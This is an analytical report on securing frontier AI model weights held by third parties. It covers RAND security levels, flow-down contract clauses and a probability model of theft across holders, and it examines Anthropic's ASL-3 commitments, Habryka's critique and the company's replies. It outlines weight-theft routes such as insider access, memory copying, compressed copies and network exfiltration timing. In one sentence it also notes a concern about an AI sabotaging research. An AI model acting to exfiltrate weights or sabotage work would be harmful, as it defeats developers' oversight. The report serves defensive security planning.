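# Security obligations for third parties that hold frontier AI model weights

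## Frontier weights, the parties that hold them and what a flow-down clause is

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they embody most of what the developer paid for. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their leading ("frontier") models, so people call those models closed. However, developers rent data centres from cloud companies, let other firms sell access to their models, and sometimes install a model on a government's own computers. Each of these arrangements can put a copy of the weights on another organisation's premises.

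The developer cannot directly guard a copy held by a third party. It can write security duties into the contract, require hardware that limits what the holder can read, and check whether the holder does what it promised. How well these measures work matters because a thief can choose which copy to try to steal. If weights are only as secure as their weakest authorised holder, the developer's own security standard does little to protect them once it has shared them.

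### Why one readable copy is enough

Running a language model takes the file of weights and a program that arranges them in the right structure (the architecture). The computer turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies them through successive layers of weights and gets a score for every possible next fragment of text (a token). It then picks a token and repeats the process. None of this involves the developer, so a holder with decrypted weights can keep running the model for as long as it has machines to run it on.

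The standard reference here is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND based largely on interviews with some thirty experts. According to the report, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them anyway. For comparison, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those prices are old, but the weights are worth stealing because running a stolen model costs so much less than training one.

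Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time. Once it does, it cannot recall the copy or confirm that anyone has deleted it. It cannot cut off the thief by banning an account, because the thief does not need one, and any safeguards it adds later will not reach the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It based this count on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

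The weights of a frontier model form a single, very large digital object, which helps defenders. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can escape in a short conversation. RAND put the size of the weights in terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or block. But this advantage depends on knowing where all the copies are, and RAND treats gathering them onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. Each new holder makes that harder by adding copies on other systems.

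### Holding the weights versus calling the model

Most customers never hold the weights. They send prompts over an application programming interface (API) and get answers, while the model stays on machines that the developer or its partner controls. Whoever runs those machines can log the traffic, cap it, refuse certain requests or cut the customer off. A party that holds a readable copy of the weights is subject to these controls only if it chooses to keep them in place.

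The line between API customers and weight holders is a little blurred in practice. With enough queries, an attacker can train an imitation of the model (distillation) or try to infer the weights themselves (extraction). RAND notes that researchers have used ordinary API access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. The experts it consulted disagreed about extraction, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Even so, an API customer has to reconstruct the model slowly and under observation, while a holder already has it on disk.

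Between the two lie intermediate arrangements, best described in the literature on outside evaluators, the organisations that test a model's abilities and safeguards independently of its developer. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use three levels of access:

- At AL1 the evaluator can query the model and see its outputs, with basic documentation.
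- At AL2 it also gets partial views of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and may be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on data of its own).
- At AL3 it has full access to the weights, architecture and training data.

Even AL3 does not require a developer to hand anything over. The developer can let an evaluator inspect weights on the developer's own machines, which gives the evaluator access without custody.

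### Who the holders are

A *cloud host* supplies the data centre and the machines, and the developer runs its own software on them. For example, an interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Amazon's cloud arm AWS, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power. Renting computers does not prove that weights are stored on them, but someone replying on Anthropic's behalf in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* wrote that the company extends its ASL-3 protections (the weight-security tier it activated in May 2025) to all its deployment environments, including cloud environments. This implies that some cloud hosts hold Anthropic's weights, because a model cannot run in a cloud environment unless its weights are there.

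A *serving partner* also operates the model for its own customers. AWS does this through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 along with OpenAI models. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each developer, which the developer cannot access. This protects the privacy of Bedrock's customers, because Anthropic cannot read what they type, but it also means that Anthropic cannot log in to the account where its own model runs.

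The *licensee* has a right to run or adapt the model for its own products. The best-known example is Microsoft, which keeps rights to OpenAI's models, including the weights, through 2032 under terms the two companies announced in October 2025. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models in its data centres, and AWS is both a host and a serving partner for Anthropic. The categories describe arrangements, so one company can fall under several at once, with different duties under each.

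The clearest case among *government customers* is Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* set out a plan to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3. Newer models have long since overtaken o3, but it was OpenAI's latest reasoning model when it was installed.

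It is hard to find a documented case of an *outside evaluator given a copy* of a closed frontier model's files. Hurel and colleagues describe a busy field that includes METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but evaluators can test a model without having custody of it. The category belongs on the list because some tests need AL3 access, and sending a copy is one way to grant it.

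### Who controls what

"Holding the weights" can involve several kinds of control, which may belong to different people. Someone who stores the files has little control over the weights if the files are encrypted and someone else has the key. An administrator may be able to reach the weights without owning the files or the key. RAND's interviewees described individuals with "break glass" access to every relevant encryption key, kept for emergencies or legal compliance. According to RAND, an attacker with physical access to a machine can usually gain meaningful access even to encrypted data, for example by planting a device that captures the key the next time a legitimate user enters it. Even a cleaner with access to the room could do this.

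| Holder | Who stores the files | Who holds the decryption keys | Who administers the machines | Who can walk up to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The host, in an account the developer rents | Usually the developer, often through the host's own key service | The host runs the hardware and base software; the developer runs what sits on top | The host's data-centre staff and contractors |
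| Serving partner | The partner, in an account it owns | Probably the partner, since its service has to load the model | The partner | The partner's data-centre staff and contractors |
| Licensee | The licensee, or a cloud host it hires | The licensee, unless the contract reserves them to the developer | The licensee or its host | Staff of whichever data centre it uses |
| Government customer | The customer, at its own site | The customer or the developer, depending on the contract | The customer, perhaps with vendor engineers | People the site admits, which on a classified system means cleared staff and escorted visitors |
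| Evaluator given a copy | The evaluator or its cloud host | The evaluator, unless the developer releases them for each session | The evaluator or its host | The evaluator's staff, or its host's |

These are the expected answers given how each arrangement works, and a particular contract can change them. For Bedrock, public documents support the storage and administration entries. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* adds that AWS operators get the minimum access a task requires, only while they need it, and that AWS logs and audits any access to systems holding customer data. "Zero operator access" refers to that customer data and shouldn't be read as a promise about the developer's weights.

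The column on keys has the least evidence behind it and is the easiest to misread. AWS lets Bedrock customers who have customised a model encrypt the result with a key they manage. Bedrock then creates a grant that lets the service use the key, because it could not run the model otherwise. So owning a key does not shut out the operator of a machine that has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Keeping the operator out requires a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the operator is not meant to be able to read.

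### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly use RAND's scale to describe how well a holder protects its copy. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined a security level (SL) for each class as the protection a system needs to thwart attackers in that class. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
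|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyists, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
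| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Trusted execution environments, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Protection against insiders, meaning people with authorised access, begins only at SL3. SL2 is not designed to stop them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. This threshold suits shared weights poorly, because every new holder adds its own administrators and technicians.

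The scale is based on 38 attack vectors in nine categories, and several of the vectors run through third parties. The supply-chain category covers the services and equipment an organisation uses, the outside code it builds on, and vendors with access to its information. In one of RAND's examples of vendor access, attackers stole a subcontractor's credential and used it to get into the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed tens of millions of background-check records. Another vector is the existence of extra, less secure copies. Uber, for example, lost user data from backups that it kept in a less protected environment. RAND concludes that attackers can still steal the weights from a poorly guarded copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

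A contract can rely on the levels only to a limited extent. RAND wrote them for AI developers, although it also considered a separate organisation running the model on its own premises, and it states that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but diverged on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A clause that requires only "SL3" therefore leaves considerable room for dispute.

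In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable with what was then available. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) offers a first set of requirements for AI data centres at that level.

### What a flow-down clause is

Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, an organisation's supply chain should be about as secure as the organisation itself. A developer needs a contract to tighten another organisation's practices, and the usual tool is the *flow-down clause*. This term requires a partner to accept duties the developer is under or has set itself, and to pass them on to its own subcontractors. If a developer promises the public that only vetted staff can reach its weights, a flow-down clause would bind the cloud host to the same rule and require the host to impose it on the firm that services its racks. The rule needs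 to reach that firm through the host because the developer normally has no contract with the firm and so has little direct control over it.

Flow-down clauses come from construction and government procurement, where a main contractor is responsible to the client for work it subcontracts. Defence contracts are the closest model, since they require contractors to pass rules for protecting sensitive information down to their suppliers.

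Anthropic's customer terms contain an everyday example of a flow-down clause. Either side may share the other's confidential information only with employees, agents and advisers who need it and who have accepted confidentiality duties "at least as protective as those provided in these Terms". The clause covers business secrets in general and would need rewording to protect weights. The terms also require the recipient to protect the information as it protects its own, so the standard depends partly on the recipient's usual practices. A developer that has committed to stopping criminal syndicates from stealing its weights would want the clause to name them as attackers the holder must guard against, however the holder protects its own files.

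## Estimating what each additional holder does to the risk of theft

A flow-down clause can set the standard a new holder must meet, but the developer still has to decide whether to hand over a copy. That depends on how much the extra copy adds to the chance that someone steals the weights. People often answer that the least secure holder determines the risk of theft. For example, Habryka wrote in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a company's weight security is "at most as good as" that of its compute providers.

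Whether this claim is right depends on how one measures security. On RAND's scale of security levels, it holds and is if anything slightly optimistic. For the probability of theft, it is too optimistic, because the total risk is at least the weakest holder's and every other holder adds to it.

### Security levels: the lowest one counts

Suppose a developer protects its own copy to SL4, two cloud hosts reach SL3 and a licensee reaches only SL2. SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop a criminal syndicate, so a syndicate will probably fail against the developer and the cloud hosts but can take the weights from the licensee. A set of readable copies therefore meets only the lowest level among its holders, here SL2, and raising any other holder's level does not change that.

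A group of holders can be less secure than the lowest security level among them suggests. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by the attackers a system can "likely" thwart, which leaves some chance of failure at each holder. If ten holders each had a 90% chance of stopping a given attacker who tried them all, and their defences failed independently, the chance that all ten would hold would be only 35%. Two SL2 holders may also have different weaknesses, and an attacker can exploit whichever suits them. RAND stresses that extra spending on one kind of defence, such as software security, does not make up for a gap in another, such as resistance to bribery.

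Outsiders often cannot tell what the lowest level is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that some developers commit to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. If that is right, a developer that reached SL5 on its own premises would lose that level for any model it placed in readable form in an ordinary data centre.

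### Probabilities: every holder counts

Levels do not show how much risk a particular holder adds. For that, let p₁, p₂ and so on stand for the chance that someone steals a readable copy from each holder within a year. If the risks are independent, meaning that a theft at one holder makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that every holder gets through the year safely is the product of their individual chances of doing so. The chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

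**Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

In this example with invented figures, the developer and two cloud hosts each have a 1% yearly risk of theft, and a licensee has a 5% yearly risk.

| Arrangement | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 7.8% |
| Developer cuts its own risk from 1% to 0.1% | 7.0% |
| Developer cuts its own risk to zero | 6.9% |
| Licensee cuts its risk from 5% to 1% | 3.9% |
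| Licensee never gets a copy | 3.0% |
| A third host joins, with a risk of 1% | 8.7% |

The total risk starts at 7.8%, well above the licensee's own 5%. Cutting the developer's risk tenfold would lower the total by less than one percentage point, and eliminating it would still leave 6.9%. Bringing the licensee up to the standard of the other holders would halve the total.

Cutting either holder's risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by about the same amount, 0.93 points for the developer and 0.97 for the licensee. The licensee matters more because it has more risk to remove. Removing each point there probably costs less too, since RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next.

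A new holder increases the total risk of theft by its own risk multiplied by the chance that nobody would have stolen the weights from the existing holders. The third host therefore adds 1% × 92.2%, or about 0.9 percentage points. When risks are small, a new holder adds nearly its full risk, so many well-defended holders can together create more risk than one poorly defended holder. Twenty holders at 0.5% each give a total risk of 9.5%, which an assessment of only the weakest holder would put at 0.5%.

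A single holder can also keep the weights in many places. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is serving users, notes that serving has to spread across rented processors, shared data centres and distant regions, and that the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. The risk assigned to a cloud host should therefore rise with the number of sites where it keeps readable copies. The risk also accumulates over time, so a constant yearly risk of 7.8% would become about 33% over five years.

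Nobody has good figures to put into the formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and evidently did not count the leaks RAND had listed as thefts. The lack of documented thefts doesn't show that the risk is low. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

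The available estimates are personal judgements, such as Habryka's guess of about 6% that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would think it worth the risk to try to take a competitor's weights within a year. Such guesses cannot support a forecast, but they are enough to compare holders. In the example, improving the licensee's security reduces the overall risk most, as long as the licensee's risk really is several times the developer's.

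### Attackers who choose, and flaws that holders share

The assumption that thefts from different holders are independent is convenient but often false. However the risks are related, the total lies between the largest individual risk and the sum of all of them, which is 5% to 8% in the example. Assuming independence gives 7.8%, near the top of that range, because two unlikely independent thefts rarely happen in the same year. The weakest-holder claim gives the bottom of the range, 5%.

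The claim is exactly right if a single attacker makes one attempt a year and knows which holder is easiest to steal from. Each figure is then the chance that an attempt on that holder would succeed. The attacker targets the licensee and succeeds 5% of the time. Extra spending on the developer's own defences does not reduce the risk, but cutting the licensee's figure to 1% cuts the total risk to 1%. Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. Some will not know who the holders are, and others will have a way into only one of them, such as a relative on the staff.

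Because attackers choose their targets, better defences in one place can also raise the risk in another. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) gives the example of a burglar who picks one of *n* identical houses at random. If one household puts up a visible alarm, the burglar avoids it, and the chance for each of the others rises from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* − 1). The effect is worse for an AI developer, because every holder has a copy of the developer's weights. Suppose the developer cuts its own risk from 1% to 0.1%, and the attackers it deters turn to the licensee and raise the risk there from 5% to 6%. The total risk is then 8.0%, slightly higher than before.

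Flaws that several holders share can lower or raise the total risk of theft. If the two cloud hosts run the same software and are always breached together, their two 1% risks count only once and the total drops to 6.9%, because a thief who already has the weights gains little from a second copy. But each host's risk would probably rise above 1%. RAND observes that well-resourced groups invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software, since they can reuse each flaw across many operations at little extra cost. A flaw that exposed several holders of frontier weights would be worth a great deal of effort to find.

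A single failure has exposed many organisations before. In 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through one of Okta's vendors. RAND reports that this gave the group access to 366 companies. A flaw known as ChaosDB let attackers remotely take over customer accounts on Microsoft's cloud. The SolarWinds attack reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and several US government departments, including the Pentagon, through a shared supplier. A developer estimating the risk from a new holder should therefore ask which suppliers that holder shares with the developer and with existing holders. If the developer and the new holder use the same login provider, the developer's extra layers of defence may not help either of them when that provider fails.

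### Copies that add less than a full share of risk

The weakest-holder argument depends on every copy being readable, equally valuable and equally easy to carry off. If one of these conditions is not met, a poorly defended holder may add little risk.

If a holder stores only encrypted weights and cannot get the key, anyone who steals its copy gets an unreadable file. This works for a backup, but for a holder that runs the model, it works only if the key goes to a trusted execution environment that has passed a check. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests that purpose-built hardware could protect weights even in national security settings where today's trusted execution environments are not enough. If hardware protection reduced the licensee's risk from 5% to 0.5%, the total in the example would fall to 3.5%. But some of the risk would move to whoever manages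 the keys. If the developer keeps the keys for every copy, a thief who breaks into its key system can read any encrypted copy they obtain, so the developer's own security matters more than before.

Losing an older or smaller model is less serious, so it makes sense to calculate the risk for each model separately. If the licensee has only last year's model, the risk of theft is 3.0% for this year's model and 7.8% for last year's. In the extreme case, where a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of them.

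A small file can contain a frontier model. RAND warns that a thief could store each weight in only four bits, a fraction of the usual precision, and still have a model that works reasonably well. It adds that with some designs, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that a partial theft is worth far less than a complete one. Until someone settles this, it is safer to count a compressed copy of the best model as a full copy.

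Some holders are also harder to reach or quicker to notice a theft. The size of the weights helps any holder that an outsider attacks over the internet. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the predictability of a model's normal traffic as a second advantage for the defender. The attacker's main advantage is that a theft can hide among the enormous number of requests users are expected to make. A licensee with a few hundred internal users may therefore spot a theft more easily than a serving partner with millions of customers, provided the licensee monitors its traffic.

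Detection prevents a theft only if it comes before the copy is complete. Copying a terabyte over the network at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours, so a holder that reviews unusual traffic every hour has a good chance of stopping it, but one that reviews it weekly does not. Network monitoring doesn't help against someone who can walk up to the machine and leave with a drive, so two holders with equally good monitoring can carry quite different risks if one lets more people near the machines.

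### What the developer's own tier still protects

A developer's own security still matters after it has shared a model. If the developer in the example let its risk rise from 1% to 10%, it would become the weakest holder, and the total risk would rise from 7.8% to 16.2%.

Stronger security at the developer also protects any model it has not shared. If a model exists only on the developer's own machines, the developer's risk is the whole risk, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% makes theft ten times less likely. The developer does have to check that no one else holds the weights. A company that trains its models in rented data centres may have placed the weights with a cloud host long before any customer sees the models.

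Training code and research know-how are another reason to keep the tier high. Someone who steals the weights can run the model but still has to learn how to build the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate five-level scale for protecting this kind of knowledge, based on 44 ways of attacking it. The scale's central principle is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the part they need, so that a single leak reveals less. A developer can share weights without sharing any of this knowledge, although a licensee that adapts the model may need some of it.

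Weak security also threatens the model's integrity, because an attacker could secretly alter the model. A thief can steal the weights from any holder, but someone who wants to plant a hidden behaviour in every copy does best to alter the original before the developer distributes it. Weak security at the developer therefore exposes every holder's users to tampering, whereas at a licensee it mainly exposes that licensee's own users. RAND's security levels don't cover integrity, though some of its measures help protect it, such as regularly comparing the software in use with a protected reference copy.

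### Why holders spend too little on security

A developer cannot assume that a holder will protect the weights as well as the developer would. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) gives a simple economic explanation. Each party chooses how much effort to make, bears its cost, and benefits if the whole system stays safe. In the weakest-link case, safety depends on the party that makes the least effort. No party gains by doing more than the others, so the one with the least to gain relative to its costs determines how much effort they all make.

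An example, again with invented numbers, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose each unit of effort costs 1, and *x* units reduce the chance of theft to e^(−*x*), so each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk. A party that would lose *v* from a theft adds effort until any more would cost more than it saves, which happens when the chance of theft reaches 1/*v*.

- A developer that stands to lose 100 would choose a 1% chance of theft.
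- A licensee that stands to lose 5 would choose 20%.
- If safety depends on the lower effort, the result is 20%, and the developer has no reason to do better than the licensee.
- If the two chose together, weighing a joint loss of 105 against a joint cost of 2 per unit, they would choose 1.9%.

Varian also finds that adding parties with different costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because each newcomer might be the one for whom effort is most expensive. Even if the developer moves first and commits publicly to a high standard, the licensee will still do only what suits itself. There is no shortfall when all the parties are identical, because each wants what is best for the group. The shortfall comes from inequality, and a developer and a licensee are usually very unequal. The developer could lose its main asset, while the licensee would lose exclusive use of something it rents.

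Cloud hosts' incentives are less clear. A host may care little about one customer's model but a great deal about its reputation for security, which a publicised theft would damage among all its customers. This may give it a stronger incentive to protect the weights than a licensee whose customers never think about who holds them.

Kunreuther and Heal identify a different problem, which can arise even between identical parties. In their model, each party chooses whether to pay for protection, which covers only losses that start on its own premises. For example, a loss of 1,000 might have a 20% chance of starting with an unprotected party and a 10% chance of spreading from an unprotected neighbour, while protection costs 185. If the neighbour is protected, paying 185 is worthwhile because it removes an expected loss of 200. If the neighbour is unprotected, paying 185 saves only 180, because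 the loss would sometimes have spread from the neighbour anyway. So either both parties protect themselves, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. Both would prefer the first outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

Protection is worth less to a party that has more unprotected neighbours. In the version of the model for computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others, protection is worth 146 to a party with three unprotected neighbours and 77 to a party with nine, and its value tends towards zero as the number grows. Model weights fit this pattern fairly well, because a licensee that relies on exclusive access loses it whether a thief steals the weights from the licensee or from a cloud host. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to unequal parties facing a loss that can happen only once, and gives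 conditions under which a change by some parties leads the rest to follow.

These models are theoretical, and neither Varian nor Kunreuther and Heal tested them on companies that hold AI weights, but they suggest what a contract needs to do. Varian shows that in the weakest-link case, where every party must take care, a contract should define a standard of care and make whoever falls below it pay. Making parties pay for any loss regardless of fault is not enough, because a party that expects full compensation has little reason to take care itself. A cap on liability would weaken the incentive to meet the standard. It also has to be possible to tell who was at fault. Kunreuther and Heal recall that investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace the suitcase that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. Tracing a theft could be similarly hard if four holders had identical copies of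 the weights.

Kunreuther and Heal also propose that airlines refuse transferred bags from any airline that doesn't screen them. A developer is in a better position to do something similar, because it decides who gets a copy. It can withhold the weights until the holder has put its defences in place, but it loses much of that leverage once it hands them over.

### Keeping the number of copies down

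RAND advises storing the weights on few systems and making each new copy a deliberate decision. At SL2 it allows extra copies inside the organisation's network if they meet the same rules and the organisation either blocks or regularly searches for copies that don't. At SL3 the weights are kept in a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and serving users, and staff cannot simply add another.

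At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each further full copy of the weights, for example one in a new data centre. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, and the organisation monitors and records the copying. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies. Weights in the cloud should be kept on a network reserved for sensitive data, on machines that no other organisation uses. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to restrict access in general. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or infeasible.

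The SL3 benchmark also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. Read literally, this would rule out a serving partner such as Amazon Bedrock. RAND may have had outside software tools in mind, since it also considered models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. A developer that claims SL3 for a model it has placed with a serving partner ought to explain how it interprets the rule.

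Reducing the number of holders can lower the risk of theft as much as extensive security work. In the example, dropping one of the two cloud hosts would lower the total risk from 7.8% to 6.9%, the same reduction as eliminating the risk of theft from the developer's own systems. This assumes the remaining host's risk stays at 1%. If that host has to open new sites to handle the extra traffic, its risk will rise and the reduction will be smaller.

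## Deciding whether a cloud host's staff fall inside the developer's security promise

A cloud host's technicians, administrators and executives can reach the machines without breaking in, so a developer has to decide whether its security standard should cover theft by them. Covering it requires defences that work against the company the developer rents from, while leaving it out exempts a group that grows with every new host.

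Anthropic is a useful example because it publishes its standard and two of its employees have publicly defended the wording. The wording leaves unclear whether the standard promises protection against a cloud host's staff. An ordinary reading suggests that it does, but Anthropic's employees have read it as excluding at least some of those staff. Anthropic kept the disputed terms when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

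### The wording of the May 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect in the month the company activated its ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard applies to models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic must keep such models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy then lists which attackers count:

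- **In scope:** politically motivated hackers, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees", and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- **Out of scope:** state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on flaws nobody else knows about (zero-days).

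A footnote narrows the "internal employees" entry. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. The promise does not cover state-compromised insiders or "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that, for weapons, the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) is more likely to cause than theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the model would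 therefore add little risk. For models that can automate AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the AI itself.

Anthropic must separately document how its models will meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment" with different safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, reviews major deployment contracts for consistency with it.

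Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) addresses this requirement in one table entry. Partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including multifactor authentication, code review by several people, role-based access, integrity checks, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval before model deployment. The entry summarizes a flow-down duty but doesn't name the partners or explain how Anthropic checks them.

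The word "equivalent" could mean that weights are as safe at the host as at Anthropic, whoever the attacker is. It could also mean that the host uses the same controls as Anthropic, arguably with the same exemptions. Anthropic doesn't promise to stop its own engineers who have access, so on that reading a host wouldn't have to stop its own administrators. In the same document, Anthropic lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the supply-chain attacks it considered. That covers a criminal who attacks a host, but it's unclear whether it also covers an attack by the host itself.

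### Habryka's argument that Anthropic falls short

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably in breach. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic promises to withstand corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Claude's weights run in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
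3. A senior executive at one of these companies could get an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by having staff alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of their choosing.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty, for example by copying the machine's memory.
5. Anthropic therefore doesn't meet its own standard.

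Habryka inferred the second step from the many cloud regions that offered Claude, and from an announcement that day that Microsoft would offer it too. A cloud company can sell access to a model that runs somewhere else, so availability alone doesn't prove this step. But later evidence supports his inference. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and both models required ASL-3 protection.

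He had no inside information for the third step. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in the data centres or access logs that the host couldn't alter. Even if it did, he argued, Anthropic could hardly confirm the host's claims about where the servers were and what the cameras covered.

The fourth step is technical, and people in the discussion disputed it. One commenter pointed out that AWS designs its servers so that no employee can log in to customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that claim. The commenter argued that being near a machine is different from having access to what is on it. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and he cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference as evidence that ordinary data centres weren't yet good enough. Who is right depends on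 the hardware and may differ from one host to another.

Habryka also anticipated the objection that Amazon or Google might be among the ten or so exceptionally capable groups that the policy excludes. He answered that an attack from inside the building needs no zero-days. He also argued that if Amazon and Google are on the list, so are many other organisations of similar ability, which makes it hard to keep the list to ten.

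Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies has an espionage team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that one of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at roughly 6%. A critic on Twitter objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain and would send executives to prison. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Anthropic's weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was below 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value, so the theft would be worth it financially unless getting caught cost more than 30% of that value. This leaves out prison, which an executive can't offset against the share price, and a 10% chance of detection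 seems low for a plot that needs several employees' help.

The odds matter less to Habryka's argument than they might seem to, because Anthropic promised to withstand certain kinds of attacker and didn't limit the promise to those with a strong motive. He said he didn't find the hosting arrangements especially reckless, but he complained that the policy committed Anthropic to something it wasn't doing.

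In a postscript, he made a more serious but less well-supported charge. He wrote that Microsoft's data centres have a reputation for weaker security than Google's or Amazon's, so attackers well below state level might be able to steal Claude's weights from them. Such a weakness would breach the standard however one defines an insider. But his only evidence was this reputation, and he said he was not confident.

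### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said that ASL-3 protections cover every deployment environment, including clouds. He added that Anthropic had made no exceptions for any of the deployments Habryka named, agreed that an exception would have been a violation, and said he couldn't discuss particular partners.

If this is right, it answers the postscript and much of the main argument. Renting a data centre wouldn't lower the standard, because the host would have to meet the same one. An executive who wanted the weights would have to get past approval rules, logs and colleagues who might report the plan. But outsiders have only Clinton's statement as evidence, and he doesn't say in his reply which attackers the protections stop.

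Habryka asked whether Clinton meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with the backing of their own executives, and wrote that Anthropic was in compliance if so. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 amendment on sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. That is a narrower claim than saying no host could extract the weights. It means that Anthropic protects the weights everywhere, but only against attackers in scope, which excludes some people at the host.

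Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, made that case at more length. He argued that the amendment excludes the threat Habryka described, for these reasons:

- In ordinary security usage, an insider is anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. He cited the definition used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.
- People with authorised access are hard to stop wherever they work. A company already has selfish reasons to keep that group small and well vetted, so a public promise about them adds relatively little.
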